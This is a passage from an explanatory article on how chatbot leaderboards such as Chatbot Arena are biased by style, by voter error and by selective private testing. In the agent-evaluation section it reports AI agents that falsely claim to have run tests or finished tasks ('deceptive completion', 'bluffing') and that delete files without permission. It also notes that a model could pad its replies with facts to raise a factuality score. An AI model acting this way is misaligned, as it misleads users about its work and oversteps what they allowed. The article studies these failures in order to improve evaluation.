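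The effect of bold also depended on the conversation. In battles with a single prompt, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, but in longer conversations this fell to 3.1%. The figure for vocabulary changed much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. One explanation is that bold influences readers more when they have little other evidence, and that after several turns they have seen how each model handles corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways, such as by asking harder questions. About 89% of the battles had only one prompt, so the overall result for bold mostly reflects single-prompt battles.

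Together, these features explain only a little of how people voted. The formatting model reproduced 63.5% of the votes, and adding length and language raised this to 64.2%. A small effect on each vote can still move a chatbot many places in the ranking when scores are close.

### Tone and emojis

To measure tone, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and label the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and any gloominess in the subject, so a warm reply about a funeral could count as positive.

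Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspect this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite refusal disappoints a user who asked for insults.

The coefficients for tone suggest a much smaller effect than these win rates do. Every reply has exactly one tone, so only the differences between the tone coefficients are meaningful. The post doesn't explain how the labels were converted to numbers. If they were standardised in the same way as length, and one reply in ten was very positive and four in ten were neutral, a very positive reply would win about 53% of decided votes against a neutral one, with everything else in the model equal. Even if only one reply in a hundred was very positive, the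 figure would be about 56%. Most of the gap between 50% and 64% therefore seems to come from other differences between the replies, such as which models wrote them and how long they were.

In the Chatbot Arena data, emojis had almost no effect on votes, and their coefficient was slightly negative. In the French data, an increase of one standard deviation in emojis was associated with 3.3% higher odds of winning, which is also small. Neither study measured whether a reply flattered the user, which it can do without emojis.

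### Waiting time

Scale AI also controlled for how long each reply took to load. Both replies appear on the screen as the models write them, so users can see which is slower, and they tended to prefer that one. Scale AI suggests that users take the delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but adds that something it did not measure may be responsible.

Some models take longer to answer because they reason at length first. Scale AI tested several Claude models with and without this extra reasoning. The versions with it did better on difficult prompts and about the same on easy ones. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra time improved some of its answers, this correction penalised the model for the time that improved them. When Scale AI applied all its controls together, the model was third, so the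 size of the penalty depends on which other controls are included.

### Which models move

Five models shared sixth place on the overall list before LMSYS applied style control in August 2024. The table shows their ranks afterward, along with that of Claude 3 Opus, which had ranked much lower.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
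| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These changes largely agreed with what people had been saying about GPT-4o mini and Claude. The effect was even larger on difficult prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place. LMSYS said Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth on the overall list and rose from fourth to third on difficult prompts. OpenAI's top model stayed first on both lists.

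The 2025 version, which controls for emojis and tone, lowered xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the plainer Claude 3.7. On Scale AI's arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth with all controls on. Controlling for length alone caused the same drop, and Gemini models wrote the longest replies on average.

Style control changed the ranking much more on France's Compar:IA, which has it switched on by default. On 27 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 ranked first with the control on and 47th with it off, while Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked 28th with it on and second with it off. In the researchers' own fit, which also included language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

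### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

The argument for removing the effect of style is that a developer can change a model's style without making it more capable. Scale AI found that two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reliably use Markdown when other companies' software called them. It chose not to instruct them to format their replies, so they may have ranked lower than they otherwise would have. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A single line of instructions might have had a similar effect, and a ranking of which model knows more law or writes better code shouldn't depend on such an instruction.

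The argument for keeping style is that readers benefit from it. The tenant may prefer a longer letter because it mentions the nine days without heating and gives the landlord a deadline. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where a reply that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. Formatting can help too. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, highlighting and similar cues in teaching materials helped people remember and apply what they had read. Those studies looked at learning from one text, though, while a voter chooses between two.

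If both arguments are partly right, style control removes both some bias and some quality. Zilinskas and colleagues tried to find out which it removes more of by comparing the French rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If style were mostly bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to those benchmarks. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests. Its correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717, compared with 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for every measured feature. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order.) Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks.

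This is weak evidence that the adjustment removed some quality. The margins of error for formatting control all included zero, and many of the same models appeared in several comparisons, so the seven results in the same direction aren't independent. The Epoch comparison covered only 38 models and left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two most dramatic cases. The benchmarks also test things like graduate-level science and programming, and a model could be excellent at these and still write the tenant a confusing letter. But the result makes it hard to claim that the adjusted French ranking is the more accurate measure of ability. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, so this conclusion counts against his own site's default setting.

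Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. That seems right, because readers use rankings for different purposes. Someone who wants to know which chatbot people enjoy using has little reason to remove the effect of style. Readers who care about the quality of the content should be wary of both rankings, and especially of a model near the top of only one.

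### Why votes alone can't settle it

A regression on past votes can't show whether voters prefer longer replies for their length or for their completeness, because both preferences can produce the same votes. Visitors to one arena might like long replies even when the extra text adds nothing, while visitors to another don't care about length but want complete answers, which happen to be longer. If the longer reply wins 56% of the time on both arenas, the length coefficient will be the same. Subtracting it would fix an error on the first arena and introduce one on the second.

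Giving each model its own strength in the formula rules out that longer replies win only because stronger models write them, but it doesn't control for differences in content between one model's replies. A model may briefly refuse one prompt and answer another carefully at length. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals, mistakes and prompt difficulty among the things they could not account for. Adding more features to the formula helps only if someone has measured the relevant ones.

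An experiment could separate the explanations by changing a reply's style but not its content. The site would randomly show some voters the original reply and others a padded version, both against the same rival. If the original and the rival are equally good, padding should raise the win rate to 56% on the arena where people like length and leave it at 50% on the other. A result of 53% would mean about half the effect came from length itself.

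Waiting time is the easiest feature to test separately, because the site can hold back a finished reply for a few seconds. Removing bold or headers is also simple, since the words stay the same. Tone is harder, because a cheerful rewrite may soften a warning the reader needed. Length is the hardest, because extra words either add information, which changes the content, or pad the reply, which makes it worse in a way that a naturally long reply may not be.

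Such an experiment would need only about 5,800 decided battles for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as big as the French figure for bold, which would raise a win rate from 50% to about 52.6%. Chatbot Arena has collected more than nine million text votes. LMSYS wrote in August 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, but the operators' 2025 analysis of tone relied on ordinary votes again. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment like this in September 2026. They also predicted that formatting should sway people more in conversations with one prompt than in longer ones, which the experiment could test.

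*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had been asked to improve. Readers tended to prefer the reworded versions, mostly because they were clearer and more exciting, though many had no preference and some preferred the originals. This supports the idea that wording alone can affect people's choices, but the readers were judging scientific prose rather than chatbot answers, and a model that rewrites a text may also change its meaning.

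*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a closer method, but its judges are language models, which tend to favour their own replies. When the researchers rewrote the replies of a small Llama model in a more attractive style, its favouritism score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. For a small Qwen model and a humorous style, the score fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. Style therefore accounted for part of the favouritism, and something else, possibly content, accounted for the rest. An arena could use the same method with human voters to measure how much of the preference for long or heavily formatted replies comes from style.

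If a clean experiment showed that bold type alone wins votes, we still wouldn't know whether bold distracts people from the content or helps them find what they need. To tell these apart, the experiment would have to include answers whose quality is already known. For example, if one of the tenant's letters cites a regulation that doesn't exist, the experiment would test whether putting the citation in bold makes her more likely to choose that letter.

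## Checking whether voters choose the better answer

Checking whether votes go to the better answer requires another way to determine which answer is better. In 2024, the founders of Chatbot Arena asked other people to judge past battles again. In 2026, the company also began using software to check the factual claims in replies and how models behave when they carry out tasks.

### The founders' check of 2024

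Chiang and colleagues drew battles at random from two match-ups. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, faced Meta's Llama-2-13B in one and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo in the other, both weaker models. Berkeley graduate students and GPT-4 judged the same replies the voters had seen. The table shows how often each pair of judges, including the voters, agreed.

| Judges compared | Battles with Llama-2-13B | Battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
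|---|---|---|
| Voters and student 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and student 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Student 1 and student 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voters and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They estimated that voters agreed with students 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the students agreed with each other, and they blamed most of this gap on voters who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. But the gap was about 14 points in the Llama battles and only 1 point in the GPT-3.5 battles, where one student agreed with the voters more often than with the other student. With 160 battles, an agreement rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

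The agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. Two judges who both pick the same model most of the time will often agree even if neither reads the replies. Against Llama, GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of the votes, and student 1 chose it in 89.4% of the battles. If both had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed this often:

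0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75%

They agreed 72.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. Across all four comparisons between voters and a student, agreement was 73% to 83%, and random picking would give 67% to 75%. The chance figures are rough because they ignore ties, but the check still mostly shows that voters and students both tended to prefer the stronger model. This is useful because a ranking depends on votes being right on average, but it's weak evidence that any particular vote was right.

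The students also preferred GPT-4 Turbo more strongly than the voters did. On the leaderboard's scale, its share of the votes against Llama amounts to a lead of about 254 points, while the two students' choices amount to leads of about 370 and 329. Careless voting could explain the difference. If 18% of voters had chosen at random and the rest had chosen as the students did, GPT-4 Turbo would have won about 81% of the votes, which is about the share it actually won.

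Random mistakes of this sort bring the models' scores closer together without changing their order. Mistakes that favour one kind of reply are worse, because collecting more votes doesn't cancel them. If 55% of voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one, collecting ten thousand votes only makes the wrong result look certain.

The check could not show how well voters tell strong models apart. The leading models are now much more closely matched, and judges who agree that GPT-4 Turbo beats Llama may well disagree about two excellent models whose mistakes are subtle. When a student and a voter disagreed, the check also couldn't show whether the voter had missed an error or the student had misunderstood what the voter wanted. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had studied helpfulness but not safety.

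### Surge AI's review

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, came to a much harsher conclusion. It reviewed 500 of the arena's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that visitors skim for about two seconds and then reward length, bold type and confidence.

In one example, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing reply correctly explained that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter. In another example, about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning reply placed the line at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing reply correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

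Anyone can check the cake-pan example, whatever they think of Surge's motives. The 52% figure is harder to interpret. If every vote were for A or B, a reviewer tossing a coin would disagree with about half of them, so 52% disagreement would mean the votes in Surge's sample carried no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with voters preferring GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B four times in five. Surge may have counted a tie as a disagreement whenever its reviewers had a preference, or its sample may have contained many battles between closely matched models.

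The main text of Surge's article doesn't describe how the company chose the votes or who reviewed them, and it gives no timings to support the two-second claim. Most importantly, it doesn't report how often two Surge reviewers agreed. The Berkeley students sometimes disagreed with each other even after fact-checking, so some of Surge's disagreements with voters would probably have arisen between any two careful readers.

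Surge also has a commercial interest in the question. According to Sacra's *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*, a profile of Arena's business, Surge sells simulated tasks with automatic scoring to AI labs as well, so it competes with Arena for customers. Its argument about incentives is still reasonable. A rating company can retrain or dismiss a worker who keeps missing false statements, while Chatbot Arena doesn't dismiss volunteers for this and usually can't tell that they missed anything. But paid raters still wouldn't know what the visitor wanted, and they may also hurry.

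### Mistakes a voting user can and can't notice

Voters are good at catching a chatbot that has misread their request. A tenant who wanted a letter asking for a repair will notice immediately if one chatbot's letter demands a rent reduction instead.

She could find other mistakes with some effort. A baker can work out the areas of two pans, and a programmer can run the code before voting. But people often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, and someone who asks which pan to use has probably not done the calculation. Visitors are therefore least able to judge replies to the questions they most need a chatbot to answer.

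Other mistakes, such as the invented regulation in the tenant's letter, are hard for the person who asked to notice, because a false statement about a drug or a tax rule reads just like a true one. Omissions are even harder to notice. If neither letter mentions that the tenant must give written notice before withholding rent, nothing in the text will prompt her to ask about it.

Seeing two replies at once helps a little. When one reply claims that the pans are equal and the other denies it, the visitor learns that one of them is wrong. If she doesn't look up the answer, she can judge only by how the replies are written, including the length and formatting that already influence votes. If both replies make the same mistake, her vote can't reflect it unless she notices and chooses "both bad".

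Arena has tried to make its evaluations better informed. In November 2025, it began separately studying how models perform on expert-level prompts drawn from real work. People who can write such a prompt are more likely to notice a flaw in the answer, although anyone can paste in a difficult question. Arena (2026) has also experimented with a Verify Claims button, which checks the factual claims in a reply. The button can improve votes only when visitors press it before voting.

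### Careless and dishonest votes

The founders also tried to detect anomalous voters automatically, by looking for people whose votes differed from how others had voted on the same models. They tested this method on 25 users they had found by hand to be entering repetitive or meaningless input, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the program flagged 14 people, 13 of them anomalous users, but missed the other 12 anomalous users. Chiang and colleagues found that the missed users behaved normally some of the time.

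A test like this finds unusual voters, who aren't necessarily bad ones. For example, if most people prefer the confident wrong answer about cake pans, a baker who votes for the right one will look slightly unusual.

Some people may also vote dishonestly to promote a model. Researchers estimate that several hundred to a few thousand such votes could change a model's rank, and the platform has added defences against them. The published margins of error are calculated as if every vote were honest, so a small gap between two models is doubtful even when those margins are narrow.

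### Checking claims against the web

In July 2026 Arena added a measure of factual accuracy that doesn't depend on what the voter knows. Software breaks each reply in a random sample of battles into individual claims and keeps only those that someone could check online, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old." It discards opinions and details from invented stories.

Search agents, programs that look things up on the web, then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims it has already verified. If the adjustment works, about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true. This gives little information about any single claim, but it makes averages more reliable.

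The software averages the probabilities for the claims in each reply and turns the difference into a result for the battle:

factual result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(average for A − average for B) / T))

A result of 0.5 is a tie, and a result near 1 is a clear win for A. Arena sets the constant T so that factual results vary about as much as votes do.

If only one reply makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie on facts when those claims are true on the whole, and that reply loses when they are false on the whole. If neither reply makes any, the battle doesn't count towards the factual part of the score. A model that refuses to answer therefore never loses on facts, and Arena relies on the votes to penalise it for being useless.

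Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry strengths to both kinds of result, giving 75% of the weight to votes and 25% to facts. For models close in strength, the combined score is roughly a weighted average, so a model that leads another by 20 points on votes but trails it by 60 on facts would end up about level. Arena expects this weighting to keep inaccurate models away from the top. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that facts don't get more weight because the checking is pedantic, and because a reply with a lot of information that is 90% true can be more useful than a very short one without any errors.

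By the time of the launch, Arena had labelled more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 battles in its search mode, where models can look things up. In the text battles, models made an average of five claims per reply, and 87% of the claims were true. If mistakes were independent, about half of the replies with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, since mistakes tend to cluster in the same replies. In search mode, 89% of claims were true, which suggests that web access doesn't remove the problem, although people ask different questions there.

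The accuracy of claims also varied slightly by subject. Models did best on mathematics, reasonably well on software, medicine and science, and worst on legal and government questions. The tenant still has reason to be careful, because a letter about her legal rights falls into the weakest category and she is unlikely to spot the errors herself.

### Do the votes follow the facts?

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how models scored on votes and how they scored on factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained points or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

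Over time, voters have come to prefer the newer models of nearly every developer, but OpenAI was the only developer whose main models also became steadily more accurate. Gemini 2.5 remained the most accurate Gemini series even after newer ones came out. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both in the top ten by votes in November 2026, but they were less accurate than Opus 4.5. Grok 4.3 was more accurate than the Grok 4.1 series, but voters liked it much less.

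These findings are good evidence that a high rank doesn't guarantee accuracy. They are weaker evidence that voters ignore the truth, since accuracy differs only modestly between models and voters also care about whether a reply answers their question. A more direct test would be to count how often the more accurate reply won the vote in battles where the difference in accuracy was clear. Arena could do this with the battles it has already checked, because each has both a vote and a factual result.

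The factual score also has weaknesses. It gives trivial and crucial claims equal weight, so an invented regulation in the tenant's letter lowers the score no more than a wrong date in a film review. It also depends on how many other claims the reply makes. A reply with two claims, one of them false, has an average of about 50%. Adding eight true claims would raise the average to about 90%, but the false claim would be just as harmful. A model could therefore improve its score by adding safe facts. Arena points out that a long reply full of facts may seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing more errors.

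Another concern is that AI systems do the checking. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do. This bias should be smaller when the checkers judge whether a single claim is true rather than which reply is better, but they can still make the same factual errors as the models they check, or rely on the same bad website.

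Software trained to imitate voters can't be used to check whether they choose the better answer, because it learns their mistakes along with their good choices. Arena has trained a reward model of this kind on millions of votes, and it predicts people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than leading chatbots acting as judges. It can stand in for voters when there are none.

Arena launched the factual score as an option that readers have to switch on. The default ranking continued to reflect only the votes.

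### Checking what agents did

Some false claims can't be checked with a web search. Arena's help page gives the example of a model that writes "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none. Such claims are common from agents, which are chatbots that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and searching the web. The user may see little beyond the final message, and a voter has no better way to judge it.

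Arena has a separate mode for this kind of work. In one week in 2026, people gave its agents 160,480 tasks, about a sixth of which involved writing code. Sessions averaged 16 or 17 tool calls, which are steps in which the agent used other software. Most people began by handing over a whole job, then took back some control after seeing the first result.

Arena (2026) doesn't use pairwise votes to rank agents. It assigns a model to each session at random, measures how the session goes, and compares each model's average result with the average over all the models. Random assignment means that no model systematically gets easier tasks or more patient users. When the ranking started in June, Arena measured five things:

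- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction
- how quickly the agent recovered when one of its commands failed
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

The session log is enough to measure failed commands and calls to nonexistent tools. Success marks, praise and accepted corrections depend on what the user noticed, so they have the same weakness as votes. Arena observed agents that left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls bluffing. This was rarer than leaving work openly unfinished, but a user who is fooled may click the approval button and thank the agent.

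On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index to measure such conduct directly. Alignment here means that an agent acts as its user intended. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions, or about 3,300 per model. According to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, a report on Arena's latest funding round, the index mainly checks for actions the user didn't request, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

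GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. IT之家 reported that OpenAI models took several of the top places, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena still found serious failures among the leading models, such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they hadn't. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed alignment among the regular agent rankings.

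Some of these failures are easier to establish than others. A session log can show whether the agent ran a test, and a reviewer can compare that with what the agent told the user. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the agent had permission to delete a file, because that may depend on how they read the user's request. The user is the best person to ask what she meant, but she may not find out until late that the file is gone.

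Arena also has a financial interest in being seen as neutral. It sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. On the day it introduced the index, it announced $200 million in new funding and said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party that tests whether AI is safe in real use. The index would be more convincing if outside researchers could examine a sample of the sessions and reach the same verdicts.

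## Testing several versions privately and publishing one

Developers also use the arena before releasing a model. A company finishing a new chatbot usually has several candidate versions, each trained a little differently, and can enter them in battles under code names. Visitors who vote for one of these versions learn only its code name.

The operators have had a public policy on these private tests since March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). Under it, they add the unreleased model under an anonymous label and leave it in battles until its rating settles or the developer withdraws it. They then send the developer the rating and a sample of the votes, and take the model off the site. The public ranking lists only models that anyone can download or use through a company's service, so the operators never publish the score of a version that its developer decides not to release.

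In April 2025 Singh and colleagues argued that this arrangement distorts the ranking. They wrote that a few large companies could enter many versions at once, release whichever scored best and leave no public trace of the rest, a practice called selective disclosure. In the abstract of the version that later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they no longer name Meta and write only that one provider tested 27 private versions before releasing a model that took second place.

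### Counting the private versions

The operators don't publish a list of private tests, and Singh and colleagues found that the battle records the operators release leave these tests out. The researchers therefore counted the tests using battles they had collected from the site between January and March 2025. When a model had an unfamiliar code name, they asked it who had made it, and if it named the same company in reply to several prompts, they counted it as that company's.

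"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all in March, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, nearly all of them Gemini models, and Reka had one. The paper found none from academic labs. Including the separate leaderboard for models that read images raises Meta's count to 43.

These counts are approximate. A chatbot trained on another company's output may name the wrong maker, so Singh and colleagues published the code names to let developers correct any errors. A sample of about 5,800 battles can also miss versions that rarely appeared, which would make the counts too low. The three months also included Meta's launch, and another company might have had a similar count before its own launch. Arena disputed several of the paper's figures in its reply but didn't dispute the count of 27.

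404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* (2025) went further than the audit, reporting that companies such as OpenAI and Google frequently manipulated the ranking. Singh and colleagues could see private scores only for their own models, so they don't know which versions a company dropped or whether it dropped them for scoring badly. Meta may have chosen among its 27 versions partly on cost or coding ability. According to the platform, OpenAI had tested only about three or four unreleased models since January.

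Singh and colleagues also point to some quick changes at the top of the list. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Gemini model retook first place a day later. They doubt Google could have topped the list twice in a week without testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but Google published both scores, so the episode isn't evidence of whether it withheld others.

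### The researchers' own stake

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Others work at universities and at the Allen Institute for AI, which also builds language models. The Cohere researchers wrote to the operators in November 2024 because one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles, and during that exchange they learned that some developers were testing several versions privately.

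Arena replied that it had treated Cohere well, testing nine unreleased models for the company since January 2025, including image models. This was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never used private tests before and started only to measure how much they helped. Both accounts can be true. Cohere got access once it knew to ask, but that doesn't tell us whether other small developers knew they could ask.

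As Arena says, its rules on private testing had been public for more than a year, but the 2024 text never mentions testing more than one version, so developers wouldn't have learned from it that they could test several. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several, which amounts to admitting that the policy hadn't done so.

### How much luck adds

If a developer enters 50 copies of the same model, their scores will differ by chance because each copy collects its own votes. If the developer then publishes only the highest score, it will be too high, even if every vote was honest and the operators calculated every score correctly.

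By the rule of thumb for standard errors, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so luck adds about 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points to the best score among 50 equally good versions. Similarly, if someone tosses 50 fair coins 3,000 times each, the coin with the most heads will come up heads about 52% of the time.

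The table gives the average gain from luck, in points, when a developer publishes the best of several equally good versions.

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The gain from publishing only the best of several versions grows more slowly with each version added, so most of it comes from the first ten. It shrinks faster than it grows as each version collects more votes.

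Arena's own simulation, based on real arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The rule of thumb gives 14, probably mostly because it ignores ties. If 36% of votes are ties or "both bad" votes that count as half a win, the standard error falls by a fifth and the gain comes to 11 points. The critics' argument and Arena's simulation therefore give roughly the same estimate of how much luck adds.

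Eleven points is more than the gap between the first two models in November 2026, but less than half the gap between the first and tenth. A lucky pick can therefore decide which of several close rivals comes first, but it can't lift a mediocre model to the top.

Selection also undermines the published margins of error. For a single version, the chance that its whole 95% interval lies above its true strength is 2.5%. For the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong versions it is about 50%, and for the highest-scoring of 50 it is about 72%. Readers can't detect this from the interval, which looks the same whether the developer tested one version or fifty.

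### Fresh votes

Arena's main answer is that the effect of luck shrinks after release. A released model keeps taking part in battles, and the new votes are as likely to make its score too low as too high. If the old votes still count, the remaining error is roughly the original error multiplied by the private votes' share of all the model's votes. A score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes would be about 5 points too high after 3,000 new votes and about 1 point too high after 27,000 new votes.

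Popular models do collect that many votes, and several in the top ten had more than 45,000 by November 2026. The platform is right that the luck largely disappears for these models. But the error is largest on launch day, when the developer announces the model's rank and reporters repeat it.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform's technical note that calls the bias tiny, also assumes that each version has at least 3,000 votes. According to Arena's reply, however, the site had been announcing scores for privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the luckiest of 50 equally good versions scores about 17 points too high, or 14 after allowing for ties. Arena's policies since September 2025 require only 1,000 votes, though they add that the number is typically higher.

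### When the versions really differ

The versions a developer enters usually differ. One may write longer replies or handle follow-up questions better, and if voters prefer it, they will keep preferring it after its release, so this part of the gain also shows up in new votes.

The more the versions truly differ, the more of the top version's lead is real. If 27 versions get 3,000 votes each and their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average, of which about 38 are real and 4 are luck. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the highest score will be about 16 points above the average, of which about 6 are real and 10 are luck. The real share of the lead is the variance of the true strengths divided by the total variance of the scores.

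Arena sees nothing wrong with the part of the gain that comes from choosing a better model. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any sizeable boost must come from substantial improvements in the model. *Feedback on Figure 7* says the critics confuse this kind of choice with random error.

The distinction is correct, but the claim about improvements holds only if voters reward improvement and little else. A typical difference in length alone is associated with a gain of roughly 40 points for the longer reply. A developer could test two versions that answer questions about tenancy law equally well, find that visitors prefer the wordier one, and release it. That version would keep its extra points however many new votes came in, but the tenant with the broken boiler would get no better advice. Another developer might gain the same 40 points with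 a version that interprets requests more accurately, and the votes from the private test would look the same.

Choosing among versions also affects comparisons between companies. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly stronger on average, and let only the weaker family's developer test several versions. The weaker family ranked higher. For example, suppose company A's versions average 1200 points and company B's average 1215, each with a standard deviation of 20. If A tests 20 versions and releases the highest scorer, that model's true strength will average about 1236. If B chooses without arena votes, its released model will average about 1215.

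The ranking would be right about these two models, because voters do prefer A's. It would be a poor guide to which company generally builds models that people prefer, since A had twenty tries and B had one. B may also have had another version that visitors would have liked more than A's. Singh and colleagues point out that developers commonly finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and that a clear lead on the arena can decide which one they release. Private tests can therefore affect which chatbot the public gets as well as its score.

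### Two live tests

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers used only two copies to avoid taking up more of the volunteers' time.

Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. It also complained that the researchers had left out the margins it had given them, and quoted the lower score as 1054. The current version of the paper includes the margins, which are about 20 points either way for each copy, corresponding to about 1,000 votes. With so few votes, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

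Arena is right that the test detected only noise, but noise alone is enough to support the critics' argument. A developer who had both scores and could publish one would choose the copy with 1069, 8.5 points above the pair's average. The test is better seen as an illustration of selective disclosure than as a measurement of it.

The researchers' other pair consisted of two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, a larger model. Each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and Cohere's internal tests had put both among the finalists. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error were wider than the first pair's, and the 38-point gap is uncertain by about 34 points either way. Two identical models with these margins would differ by at least that much only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably do prefer one version to the other, but the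 true gap could be anything from a few points to about 70. We can't tell from one pair how much Meta would have gained from testing 27 versions, but the result makes it plausible that one company's finalists can differ enough for the choice between them to matter more than luck.

### The disputed simulation

The most quoted number in the dispute, the paper's claimed boost of about 100 points, came from a simulation of how much a developer gains by testing more versions. According to Arena, the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200, with a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and reported the highest. Arena objected that the spread alone determined the result.

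The objection is sound. The highest of 10 draws lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so a 100-point gain from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of 65 points. The best and worst versions would then typically be about 200 points apart, and voters would prefer the best to the worst about three times in four. A gap that large is hard to believe among 10 finalists from the same company.

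Singh and colleagues later changed their method. Their current simulation generates individual battles, fits a Bradley-Terry model to them and averages the highest score over many runs. With 20 versions, the gain is about 50 points. A summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions, but that figure appears to come from the earlier simulation, so the 50-point estimate is the better one to use.

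Even this figure depends on an assumption about how much the versions differ. A 50-point gain from 20 versions implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce a gain of about 12 points at 3,000 votes per version, or 9 after allowing for ties. If the simulated versions had a similar number of votes, most of the 50-point gain would therefore come from real differences in voters' preferences. The gap between the two larger Aya models is consistent with a standard deviation of 27 points, but also with one of 10 or 50.

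Arena has the scores of every private version, so it could narrow the range by reporting the typical spread among one developer's versions, without naming the developer or the models.

### The rejoinder

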